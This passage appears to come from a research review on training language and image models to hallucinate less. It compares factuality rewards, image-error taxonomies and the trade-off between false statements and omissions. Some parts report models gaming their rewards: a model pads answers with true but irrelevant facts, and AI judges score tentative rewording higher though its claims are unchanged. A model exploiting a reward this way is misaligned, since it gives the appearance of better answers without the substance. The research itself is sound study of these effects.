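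which is close to precision, with 1 added so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. The researchers then tried adding a small reward for detail, based on $F$, and one for relevance, which an answer earned if a language model preferred it to the original model's answer. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

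| Qualities rewarded | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding precision alone made answers more accurate but less useful. Rewarding detail as well made both effects stronger, because the model added general facts that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early run, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then adding many correct facts about immigration law. The errors had shifted into relevance, a category that was not scored. Adding a relevance reward largely reversed this shift and raised the win rate above 50%, but lowered precision by 1.6 points.

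In Chen and colleagues' table, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 after training only for factuality, although they also write that this training made answers much shorter and less detailed. The loss of detail came earlier, when they fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten answers to each question and supported claims fell to 17.5. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point to a likely reason that reinforcement learning didn't continue the decline, which is that the added 1 in the "precision" reward's formula mildly favors answers with more claims. One correct claim out of one earns 0.5, while 30 out of 30 earn 0.97.

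Amatya and colleagues couldn't reproduce gains as large as Chen and colleagues', but they ran only about a tenth of the training and updated only a small set of added parameters. Their precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original paper, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. Adding the relevance reward made no measurable difference in this shorter run. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and earned 0.84 out of 1 for factuality. The relevance reward could add at most 0.1, so even a correct judgment of relevance could do little to offset that score.

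True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies. That figure alone doesn't show that the reward caused them, because the other methods that produced long answers had them in up to 46%. The better evidence is that the reward rose with the number of such claims, so with longer training the model could have raised its reward by adding more of them.

### The same category with different scoring rules

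A third way of rewarding factual accuracy reduced coverage, as Chen and colleagues had feared. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave an answer a reward of 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. They trained two newer models, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and measured coverage by how much of the required information on each question's checklist the answers contained. With this reward alone, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, while its coverage score fell from 0.459 to 0.334. The DeepSeek model's coverage score fell from 0.364 to 0.163. Its answers shrank so quickly in early runs that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

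All three experiments rewarded accurate statements, and none of the runs compared here had a separate reward for completeness. Yet completeness rose slightly in the first experiment, supported detail rose in the second, and coverage fell in the third. The way each reward adds up over an answer may explain much of the difference. Suppose each sentence makes one claim and has a 90% chance of being accurate, independently of the others.

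| Reward for factual accuracy | Average reward, 5 sentences | Average reward, 15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: add 0.5 for each accurate sentence, subtract 0.5 for each false one | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Chen and colleagues: accurate claims divided by all claims plus one | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues: 1 if every sentence is accurate, otherwise 0 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The first rule strongly favors longer answers, the second slightly favors them, and the third favors shorter ones. A list of error categories doesn't specify the scoring rule, so two teams could drop the same category from the same list and see omissions increase for one and decrease for the other. However, no experiment here changed the scoring rule while keeping the model and questions the same, so differences between the models and tasks may also have contributed to the results.

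Wang and colleagues then gave accuracy and coverage equal weight in the reward. Both models improved on both measures, with coverage reaching 0.480 for Qwen3-4B and 0.457 for the DeepSeek model. The same kind of judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, which may inflate these results, but the difference from the accuracy-only runs is large. When only coverage was rewarded, the share of fully supported answers from Qwen3-4B fell from 21.4% to 9.7%, and the number of factual sentences more than doubled.

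*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in answers to medical questions. Rewards based only on coverage produced longer answers with more unnecessary or false content, much as T5 copied whole passages without its relevance model. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, these answers beat the original model's only 22.1% of the time. When the rewards also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the win rate rose to 74.1%, and the answers were shorter but had similar coverage.

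## Object, attribute and relation errors in image descriptions

Errors in image descriptions are usually divided into object, attribute and relation errors. Relations include both how two objects interact and where they are relative to each other. Jing and Du trained a separate reward model for each category, then repeated the training of the image-description model with each reward model left out in turn. Researchers define "attributes" and "relations" differently, so the interpretation of the results for those categories depends on the definitions used.

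### Where the categories begin and end

Suppose a photo shows a kettle near the left edge, but its description reads, "A kettle stands on the right side of the picture." *HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), a dataset of about 155,000 texts with errors labeled word by word, classifies an object's position in the image as an attribute because it concerns only one object. *FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with the usual three categories, also classifies location as an attribute. But *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) groups an object's location with its type at the object level.

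| Mistake in the description | Yan and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Survey by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle on the wrong side of the picture | Attribute | Attribute | Object |
| Kettle on the wrong side of the stove | Relation | Relation | Scene |
| Kitchen described as an office | No category | Scene | Scene |

The survey points out that the three-part taxonomy can't capture scene errors, such as the one in the last row. Park and colleagues add a fourth category for these errors, covering weather, places and locations.

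Papers also categorize wrong numbers differently. The survey treats them as object errors, while Jing and Du put counting questions under attributes when they test their model. However, their labeling instructions may miss such errors, because one of the examples they gave ChatGPT reduces "several cows" to the claim that there are cows.

Two tests can also use the same category name for very different ranges of errors. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes relation errors in the AMBER benchmark as wrong spatial or semantic relationships between objects. But AMBER's 1,664 relation questions all ask whether two objects are in direct contact, according to the wording given in *Image Tokens Matter* (2025), so a model that always confused left and right could answer them all correctly.

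One error can also cause others. If a description mentions a toaster beside the stove and there is no toaster, the relation is false as well. *PerturboLLaVA* (2025) counts the false relation as part of the object error, not as a separate one. By contrast, when a model wrongly says that an object exists, Yan and colleagues also mark its answers about that object's attributes and relations as wrong.

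These differences matter for training when developers drop a category or give it a low weight. If they drop the attribute category, a description that misstates an object's position in the picture goes unpenalized under Park and colleagues' definitions but is still penalized under the survey's.

### How Jing and Du trained on the three categories

Jing and Du produced their labels by having ChatGPT split descriptions into claims and LLaVA 1.5 check them. From a sentence about a cat lying on a red velvet couch, ChatGPT was supposed to extract two object claims (there is a couch, there is a cat), two attribute claims (the couch is red, the couch is velvet) and one relation claim (a cat is lying on a couch). LLaVA 1.5 also makes errors when it describes images, but Jing and Du argue that it makes fewer when it only has to check one short claim.

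A segment with no claim of a given type got a third label, separate from "error" and "no error". The relation model therefore didn't have to treat a sentence without relations as one with correct relations. ChatGPT's instructions also excluded atmosphere from what counts as an object, so LLaVA 1.5 would have nothing to check in a remark about a scene's mood.

Jing and Du used 3,500 examples to train the three reward models, each a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. They then trained a smaller LLaVA model with PPO on 14,000 examples, asking it to describe each image in detail.

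### What happened without each reward model

Jing and Du tested the results with several metrics. CHAIRi is the percentage of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, so lower is better. POPE uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, and FaithScore checks claims about objects, attributes and relations together. Higher scores are better on both.

| Reward models used | CHAIRi | POPE | FaithScore |
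|---|---|---|---|
| None (no reinforcement learning) | 4.8 | 81.0 | 89.1 |
| All three | 3.9 | 83.4 | 91.2 |
| Without object | 4.7 | 81.5 | 89.9 |
| Without attribute | 4.1 | 82.4 | 90.3 |
| Without relation | 4.2 | 82.6 | 90.3 |
| One model without error types | 4.7 | 81.4 | 89.5 |

Out of every 1,000 objects mentioned, 48 were false without reinforcement learning and 39 with all three reward models. Without the object reward model, 47 were false, so about a ninth of the improvement remained. On POPE, which also tests only objects, about a fifth remained. Most of the reduction in object errors therefore depended on labels for those errors, as expected under the persistence view.

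The attribute and relation models still helped reduce false objects. The number of false objects rose from 39 to 41 per 1,000 without the attribute model, and to 42 without the relation model. This is spillover, but the differences are small and Jing and Du report only one score per version, so some could be due to chance.

The labels also overlap, so the spillover doesn't have to mean that the policy learned to look at images more carefully in general. If an image has no cat, the claims that there is a cat and that a cat is lying on a couch are both false, and LLaVA 1.5 should reject both. The relation model then learns to penalize some false objects directly. Park and colleagues exclude the attributes and relations of nonexistent objects from their labels. That rule would remove the overlap and might reduce the spillover.

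The ablation doesn't score attribute and relation errors separately, so it can't show whether those errors return when their labels are removed. Removing either the attribute or the relation model reduced the 2.1-point gain on FaithScore by 0.9 points. The unlabeled errors may have come back, but FaithScore combines all three kinds of error, and the extra false objects may account for part of the loss.

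Results on another test, MMHal-Bench, hint that the harm went beyond spatial relations. Without the relation model, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 36% to 44%, or about eight more of the 96 answers. Only about a dozen of the test's questions are about spatial relations, so unless most of those went wrong, answers to other kinds of question must have got worse too.

Jing and Du split the MMHal-Bench scores by error type for the full system, which beat plain LLaVA on all three types. But this comparison is weak evidence about the reward models' effect. Plain LLaVA had a CHAIRi of 9.1, compared with 4.8 for the version without reinforcement learning, so most of the gap between plain LLaVA and the full system comes from something other than the reward models.

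The last row of the table compares typed feedback with a single reward model that had no error types. That model reduced false objects no more than the typed system did without its object model. But it used an older training method that scores a whole description at once, so the lack of error types may not be the only reason it did worse.

### Which errors are hardest to detect

A category helps only if the reward model can recognize the errors in it, and relation errors often seem to be the hardest to recognize. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer would contain a hallucination, using the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.708 for questions about relations and above 0.8 for questions about objects and attributes. Relation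 errors were also the rarest, appearing in about 6% of answers.

In Yan and colleagues' 2024 test, GPT-4V scored 88.6 on objects, 79.8 on attributes and 58.3 on relations. Their rule for nonexistent objects lowers the attribute and relation scores, but GPT-4V made too few object errors for the rule to explain the 30-point gap between objects and relations.

More recent models also tend to do worst on relations. In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 had an error rate of 14.5% on whether objects exist, 23.3% on attributes and 28.5% on relations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 22.0%, 26.0% and 37.0%. All seven GPT and Gemini models in the study did worst on relations, although the LLaVA models did worst on attributes.

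Jing and Du used LLaVA 1.5 to check the claims, and tests of that model disagree about where it is weakest. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026) tested it on objects, attributes, relations and events and found that it did worst on relations, while Yan and colleagues found that it did worst on attributes. Either way, Jing and Du's object labels were probably more reliable than their attribute labels, their relation labels, or both, and noisy labels would have weakened the reward models trained on them.

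A detector trained on relation errors can find them as accurately as object or attribute errors. Park and colleagues trained a detector to mark the exact words of each error in image descriptions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 on relations, 0.68 on objects and 0.64 on attributes, although its training descriptions had fewer than half as many relation errors as object errors. GPT-4 had inserted these errors into correct descriptions, and they may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own.

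*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer detector on the same descriptions. The detector is Qwen3-VL-8B, a general image model, further trained on nearly 30,000 examples with 12 types of error. The table shows the percentage of errors each model found.

| Detector | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before this training | 65.1 | 42.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after this training | 92.1 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
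| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 73.2 | 64.2 |

Training on typed errors nearly closed the gap between object and relation errors. So relation errors can be hard for a general model to catch without being inherently hard to catch, and a developer who wants a reward model to catch them can benefit from labeling them. But the study didn't include a model trained without relation labels, so labels for the other 11 error types might have produced some of the gain.

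Finding an error is also easier than assigning it to the right category. GPT-5.5 correctly classified almost all the object errors it found, but only about half of the relation errors. A reward system that used such a model's labels would train its relation classifier on a small, partly mislabeled sample.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether rewarding a detector for naming an error's type helps it find errors. Without the reward, the average detection score fell from 64.0 to 61.3, with most of the drop on geometry problems. On the two sets of examples about the content of ordinary images, the average was 51.2 with the reward and 50.9 without. Both versions had already learned the types from labeled examples, so this shows only that further practice in naming them added little.

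### How training changes each kind of error

Few training studies report object, attribute and relation errors separately. Zhou and colleagues did so for InternVL3.5, a family of open models, at several stages of training. That training was general and not organized around these categories. The table shows how error rates changed, in percentage points, between the instruction-tuned version and the one after reinforcement learning.

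| Model size (parameters) | Existence of objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | +3.5 | -1.7 | -0.5 |
| 14 billion | +2.0 | -1.5 | +2.5 |
| 30 billion | +0.5 | -4.8 | -1.5 |
| 38 billion | +5.0 | -2.2 | -2.0 |

At every size, errors about whether objects exist became more common and attribute errors became rarer. A score for one kind of error therefore can't substitute for scores on the others. The changes in relation errors are too small to interpret. The rates move in steps of half a point, which implies about 200 questions, so a change of two points is a difference of four answers.

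Training with detailed feedback reduces relation errors. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) computes the reward for a description by comparing individual claims about the image. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, this raised the score for spatial relations from 57.9 to 64.2 and the score for the number of objects from 44.1 to 49.8. When the reward was instead one overall score per description, with no reference description, the model got worse at identifying objects, counting them and describing their colors, partly because it left more out. In *Re³Cap* (2026), reinforcement learning improved answers to questions about relations by 4.08% on one set of images and 4.86% on another, averaged over several reward functions.

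Those results show that relation errors can be reduced, but not whether they need a separate category. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) comes closer to testing this by leaving one type of preference pair out of the training data at a time. Leaving out a type mainly lowered scores on tests with similar questions, which supports the persistence view. But leaving out the attribute pairs lowered scores on every test. The paper attributes this to how the pairs were made, because other pairs with the same questions that were made differently did not have the same effect. So the broad benefit probably didn't come from the attribute category itself.

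A listed category can also receive little feedback. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026), the training data for the smaller of two models included checks of 19,610 objects, 2,562 attributes and 897 relations, or about 22 object checks for each relation check. Relations remained the most challenging category for both models. The checks also used a fixed vocabulary of 148 object classes and 38 attribute terms, most of them colors. Errors involving other attributes effectively went unlabeled, even though attributes had a category. Xiao and colleagues reported a similar shortage of relation errors in their training pairs.

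### Training on objects alone

Some methods still reward only the correct naming of objects. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), a model writes several descriptions of an image, an object detector lists the objects in it, and the description with the lower CHAIRi (the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image) is preferred. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) also bases its reward on matching objects, but it counts missing objects as well as false ones.

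Suppose one description mentions ten objects, one of which isn't in the image, and gets every relation right. Another mentions ten real objects but puts three of them in the wrong place. CHAIRi is 10% for the first and 0% for the second, so the second becomes the preferred example, and training makes its misplacements more likely. Over many pairs, training will reduce both kinds of error if descriptions with fewer false objects also tend to have fewer wrong relations. If the two are unrelated, the effects on wrong relations will largely cancel out, and these errors will stay about as common as before.

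Some evidence suggests that object, attribute and relation errors are linked. The method in *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* targets relation errors by changing how much weight a model gives to different parts of an image. It doesn't penalize any kind of error, yet it improved accuracy on objects, attributes and events as well as relations. Relations improved the most but remained the hardest category. If several kinds of error share a cause in how a model uses the image, training against false objects could also reduce relation errors, though probably by less than training against relation errors directly.

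None of the object-only results described here reports relation errors separately, so they don't show whether training on object errors alone leaves relation errors in place. *SC-Captioner* computes separate rewards for objects, attributes and relations, so the question doesn't arise there.

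## Whether penalizing false statements makes models leave things out

Training on objects alone can reduce false objects either by making the model better at seeing what is in an image or by making it name fewer of the things it is unsure about. CHAIRi, the rate of false mentions, falls in both cases.

Suppose a kitchen photo contains ten objects, and a model has one guess for each. Five of the guesses each have a 95% chance of being right, and the other five each have a 60% chance. If the model mentions all ten, 22.5% of its mentions are false on average. If it mentions only the five likelier ones, 5% are false, but the share of the kitchen's objects it names correctly falls from 78% to 48%. The model has become more cautious without getting better at recognizing objects. Better recognition would make more of the five doubtful guesses right.

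Researchers therefore report coverage alongside CHAIRi. The usual measure is object recall, the share of the images' labeled objects that the descriptions mention. The labels often come from COCO, a collection of photos labeled for 80 kinds of objects. The AMBER benchmark has a similar measure called Cover. Neither measure detects the omission of unlabeled objects.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

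Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, measured how much of the drop in false objects a model could achieve just by naming fewer objects. The study covers four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that other teams had trained on preference data to reduce false objects. RLAIF-V learned from feedback from open models, and CSR learned from its own ratings, adjusted by a model that matches images to text. CHAIR-DPO learned from preferences based on CHAIR scores, and HA-DPO from rejected descriptions with errors inserted on purpose. All four described the same 500 COCO photos.

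| Version | CHAIRi | Recall | Kinds of object per description | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA | 14.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four versions made fewer false mentions than the original and also named fewer of the objects that were there. To separate the two effects, Lee made the original model name fewer objects without training it.

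At each step, a language model scores every possible next piece of text, including a marker that ends the description. Lee added a constant to the marker's score in the original model. Larger constants made the model stop sooner and name fewer objects. For each trained version, Lee found the constant that lowered the original model's recall to that version's level, and compared the two models' false mentions. Lee chose the constant on half of the photos and compared the models on the other half, so that the match didn't depend on quirks of particular photos.

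If $H_0$ is the original model's CHAIRi, $H_{\text{stop}}$ its CHAIRi when it stops early, and $H_{\text{trained}}$ the trained version's CHAIRi, the share of the gain that early stopping reproduces is

$$\frac{H_0 - H_{\text{stop}}}{H_0 - H_{\text{trained}}}$$

CHAIR-DPO training lowered CHAIRi by 10.5 points, from 14.4% to 3.9%. Stopping the original model's output at the same recall as the trained model's lowered it by 8.1 points, to 6.3%, which is 77% of the reduction from training.

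| Trained version | Its CHAIRi | Original model's CHAIRi at the same recall | Share of gain reproduced at equal recall | Share reproduced at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.6% | 61% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 6.3% | 77% | 14% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 6.8% | 86% | 22% |

On 500 other COCO photos, the shares at equal recall were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO's gain was too small for a reliable estimate.

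The last column shows why comparing descriptions of the same length isn't enough. The trained versions' descriptions were nearly as long as the original model's, or slightly longer for RLAIF-V, but they mentioned fewer objects. At equal recall, they were 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the original model's.

Repetition can also lower CHAIRi without removing any false objects, because CHAIRi counts every mention. If a description names a stove, a kettle and a toaster, and only the toaster isn't in the image, its CHAIRi is 33%. If it then mentions the stove and the kettle twice more each, the score drops to 14%, although the toaster is still in the text. More than half of the object mentions in Lee's COCO descriptions were repeats. But the share of false objects also fell for all four versions when Lee counted each object once per description, so repetition can't account for the whole improvement.

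### Why longer descriptions don't bring the objects back

To test whether the trained versions left objects out only because they stopped too soon, Lee made them write more by lowering the score of the end marker. RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall on COCO. Of the object mentions they added, 94% to 96% repeated something already in the description. RLAIF-V went from 2.16 to 2.17 kinds of object per description.

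Although early stopping reproduces much of the gain, the trained versions don't simply stop early. Training seems to have changed which objects they write about. They omitted 3% to 7% of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list, but 36% to 51% of those in the last third. Lee used only one prompt, which asked for a detailed description, so asking directly what else is in the image might recover more of the omitted objects.

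### What remains at equal recall

Early stopping doesn't reproduce the whole gain. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIRi was still 4.3 to 5.0 points lower than the original model's across the two sets of photos. The difference was 2.4 to 4.6 points for CHAIR-DPO and 1.3 to 2.5 for CSR. Lower recall can't explain these differences, so they are evidence that training improved accuracy. The evidence is strongest for RLAIF-V, which in a separate test was the only version with a large image-dependent preference for real objects over false ones. CSR's gain on the first set of photos was small enough that it could be due to chance.

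The untrained model can do better than it does with early stopping. When Lee asked it for a brief description, its CHAIRi was 11.5% at 79.0% recall, compared with 13.2% at the same recall when it stopped early. That difference could be due to chance, but a similar one on AMBER was statistically significant. A better prompt might therefore reproduce some of the remaining gain.

Lee also combined accuracy and coverage in one score, called F1:

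$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here $P$ is the share of named objects that are in the image, counting each object once per description, and $R$ is recall. The original model scored 76.9 and the trained versions scored 75.7 to 78.7, but none improved significantly. On the second set of photos, CSR scored 2.0 points lower than the original model.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. A common variant gives recall half as much weight as precision. On that variant, Lee's figures work out to 74.9 for the original model and 82.9 for CSR, although CSR has the lower F1. As in the example with three captions, the ranking depends on how much an omission counts against a model relative to a false object.

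Yes-or-no questions about objects show a similar pattern. The trained versions answered "yes" less often, and RLAIF-V was 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original model. When Lee shifted the original model's answers so that it answered "yes" as often as each trained version, its accuracy came within 0.8 points of that version's on every set of questions.

### Evidence from preference and reward training

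In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained the same LLaVA model on the severity-rated preference pairs that Xiao and colleagues had released. On AMBER, the rate of false mentions fell from 7.7% to between 5.2% and 5.6%, while Cover fell from 51.7% to between 49.6% and 50.4%. Ordinary DPO, which ignores severity, ended with a Cover of 49.9%, within that range. So the severity ratings probably didn't cause the loss of coverage, but they didn't prevent it either.

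For two of the versions, AI judges first screened the pairs, checking among other things that the preferred description kept the essential correct content. Coverage still fell, but the judges approved 93% of the pairs for one version and 85% for the other before any repairs, so the screening may have changed too little to matter. Alqahtani and colleagues trained each version once and give no margins of error. They also say they can't determine from their scores why coverage fell. The loss was at most 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 to 6.7 points for Lee's four versions on the same measure.

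One possible explanation is how the preference pairs are built. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026), the preferred answer in each pair is the one the image supports better, as measured by a score computed from the model's internal activity. When the two answers came from a pool of 12 different models, the preferred one was shorter in 76% of pairs, and the typical gap in length was 52%. When both came from the model in training, the preferred one was shorter in 59% of pairs, and the typical gap was 14%.

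In the first case, the answers with fewer unsupported objects often came from models that write less, so the policy learns brevity along with accuracy. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10% in one of their DPO baselines. Lee's results suggest this may not be enough for image descriptions, because two descriptions of the same length can name very different numbers of objects.

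Better labels can reduce false statements without lowering coverage. Liang and colleagues compared a model trained on their labels with one trained on an AI judge's labels. On 442 images where both models named exactly the same real objects, the model trained on their labels had a false-mention rate of 3.8%, compared with 5.6% for the other model.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about rewards in *Beyond Saying Less*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a more recent image model. When the reward for a description depended only on its rate of false objects, that rate fell to 4%, but coverage fell sharply as the model left more out. When the reward also included coverage, coverage rose, but so did the false-object rate, to 17%. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar conflict between completeness and relevance in question answering.

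Long and colleagues largely avoided the conflict by rewarding each short stretch of text separately, so an error in one part of a description no longer lost the model credit for the correct parts. They penalized any stretch that named a false object and rewarded one that named a real object for the first time. They also penalized stretches that named no objects, so the model couldn't avoid penalties by writing vague text. Coverage rose steadily while the false-object rate stayed under control.

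They also changed which objects the reward could check. One version used COCO's labels, and the other used a new list of 160 kinds of object that the model tends to mention. The method was otherwise the same.

| Labels used for the reward | Coverage of COCO's objects | Coverage of the 160 objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 64.3% | 50.5% |
| COCO's | 78.8% | 52.0% |
| The list of 160 | 73.7% | 69.6% |

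Training with COCO's labels raised coverage of COCO's objects by 14.5 points but coverage of the longer list by only 1.5. The longer list probably includes many of COCO's objects, so coverage of its other objects may not have risen at all. This fits the persistence view, because the model mostly learned to mention the objects that could earn it a reward.

However, the two lists cover the same kinds of error in different objects. Long and colleagues did not give annotators different error taxonomies, nor did Lee, Alqahtani and colleagues or Liang and colleagues. Their results show that training against false statements can increase omissions, but not how many omissions a separate category for them would prevent.

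### The same trade-off without a reward

False statements and omissions also trade off under methods that use no reward or preferences. *Less is More* (2024) changed only the examples used for ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the 20% of examples that most disrupted the model's ability to end a description reduced false objects by about 23%. Removing the examples that disrupted it least nearly doubled the length of the model's descriptions and made false objects much more common. The average length of the training examples barely changed in either case, so the difference came from what the remaining examples taught the model about when to stop.

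Other methods leave the model unchanged and alter how it chooses words as it writes. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, George Mason University, 2026) tested six such methods on three image models. On one of the models, LLaVA-NeXT, methods that produced fewer false objects also tended to produce fewer mentions of real ones. The correlation was 0.73 on COCO photos and 0.70 on AMBER, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These results are based on only a handful of methods, and two of those, CAAC and CEI, reduced false objects on COCO without leaving out more real ones.

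Fazli and colleagues tested 18 combinations of method and model on questions about fine visual detail. Only two improved accuracy by more than one percentage point, and most of the others reduced it. If the methods improved vision, they should have helped with these questions too.

Reducing omissions can also increase false statements. Visual contrastive decoding compares a model's predictions for the real image with its predictions for a distorted copy, and favors words that the real image makes more likely. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested it with yes-or-no questions about objects. The model missed fewer objects that were present but more often answered "yes" about objects that were absent. Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.4% when the absent objects were random, but fell from 83.6% to 79.3% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the photo. In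 written descriptions, the share of sentences with a false object rose from 50.2% to 54.8%. Fazli and colleagues also found that this method increased both coverage and false objects.

Si and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the model's attention, meaning how strongly it draws on each part of the image. When they increased attention to the regions the model already associated with an object, it answered "yes" more often whether or not the object was there. By their account, contrastive decoding similarly makes the model more likely to say that objects are present. They then developed a method that strengthens attention around the center of those regions, which tend to be scattered when the object is absent. The method raised accuracy on both kinds of question, to 89.8% and 85.8%, and lowered the share of sentences with a false object to 46.8%. So reducing one kind of error doesn't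 have to increase the other.

Speech recognition offers a close parallel. OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text, often invents sentences when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested a Malay version of Whisper trained partly on recordings without speech. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the standard large model. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the large model.

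The Malay version started from a smaller model, Whisper Turbo, not the large model. Whisper Turbo scored 80.7% and 68.0% on the same two tests, so the comparison hardly changes. The focus on Malay is a bigger problem. The test phrases were in 83 languages, and the Malay version did badly in most languages other than English and Malay, so some of the missed phrases may have nothing to do with the training on non-speech.

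Zolkepli then ran a cleaner experiment with 33 pairs of training runs. One run in each pair used mostly recordings without speech. The other added synthetic recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the model had to transcribe those phrases when they were spoken. Without these recordings, the model recovered at most 60.2% of spoken phrases, down from 69.8% before training. Adding them improved recovery in 32 pairs and reduced invented words in 31.

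The added recordings also lowered the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%, so the improvement may come partly from a better balance of examples and not only from those particular phrases. All these runs used ordinary fine-tuning on correct transcripts. They show that a model can learn to return an empty transcript when it shouldn't if most of its training examples have empty transcripts, but they aren't evidence about reward models.

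### When saying less is the right choice

A model that isn't sure whether there is a toaster in the kitchen arguably shouldn't mention one. On this view, some of the lost coverage is a benefit of training, because the model has learned not to guess.

Lee's data support this in part. On the second set of photos, about 73% of the distinct objects the original model named were in the photos. Of the objects it named but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR left out, only 38.5% to 41.8% were in the photos, so most of what the trained versions omitted was wrong.

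Suppose 40% of those guesses are correct. For every ten that a trained version leaves out, it avoids six false objects and omits four real ones. Putting them back is worthwhile only if omitting a real object is more than 1.5 times as bad as including a false one. Lee added the guesses the original model was most confident about back into the trained versions' descriptions. CHAIR-DPO's recall rose from 64.6% to 79.5%, close to the original model's 80.1%. But the share of distinct objects that were false rose from 7.6% to 25.0%, nearly the original's 26.9%.

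Caution is useful only when it depends on how likely the model is to be wrong. A speech recognizer that drops clearly spoken phrases does not meet this condition. Lee's trained versions do better, but they still left out many real objects that the original model had mentioned. Some of these omissions were avoidable, because the original model's confidence was a moderately good guide to which of the omitted objects were real, scoring 0.68 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

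A model could also mention a doubtful object and mark it as uncertain, which gives the reader more information than leaving it out. Training may not teach it to do this well. Liang and colleagues reworded a model's answers to sound more tentative, for example by changing "there is" to "there appears to be", and added stock openings that referred to the image. Three AI judges all gave the reworded answers higher scores, even though the true and false claims in them had not changed. After DPO on preferences from AI judges, LLaVA used 2.3 times as many tentative phrases as before.

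## How rubric-trained models treat faults the rubric does not list

Language models trained with rubrics tend to say too much because most rubrics reward them for what they include, whereas image models that lose reward for false statements tend to mention less.

Chen and colleagues' survey describes how rubrics, which are weighted checklists, let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as giving medical advice. Like the writer of an error taxonomy, the writer of a rubric must choose what to include, because anything left off the list does not affect the reward.

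### How a rubric becomes a reward

A person or a language model writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each one a weight. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets, as judged by the verifier model:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. A criterion can also target a fault by giving credit for avoiding it, as in "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

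Suppose the weights in a rubric add up to 20. An extra paragraph that meets one more criterion, with a weight of 2, raises the reward by 0.1. If the paragraph also contains two false statements that no criterion covers, the reward still rises by 0.1.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Six of its seven criteria are about content, including the dose formula, the calculation steps and the recommended amount. The seventh, labeled a "pitfall", penalizes an answer that gives only the full calculated dose without mentioning the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. An answer could do well on all seven and keep its full reward despite adding a false claim about another drug.

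### What rubrics improve

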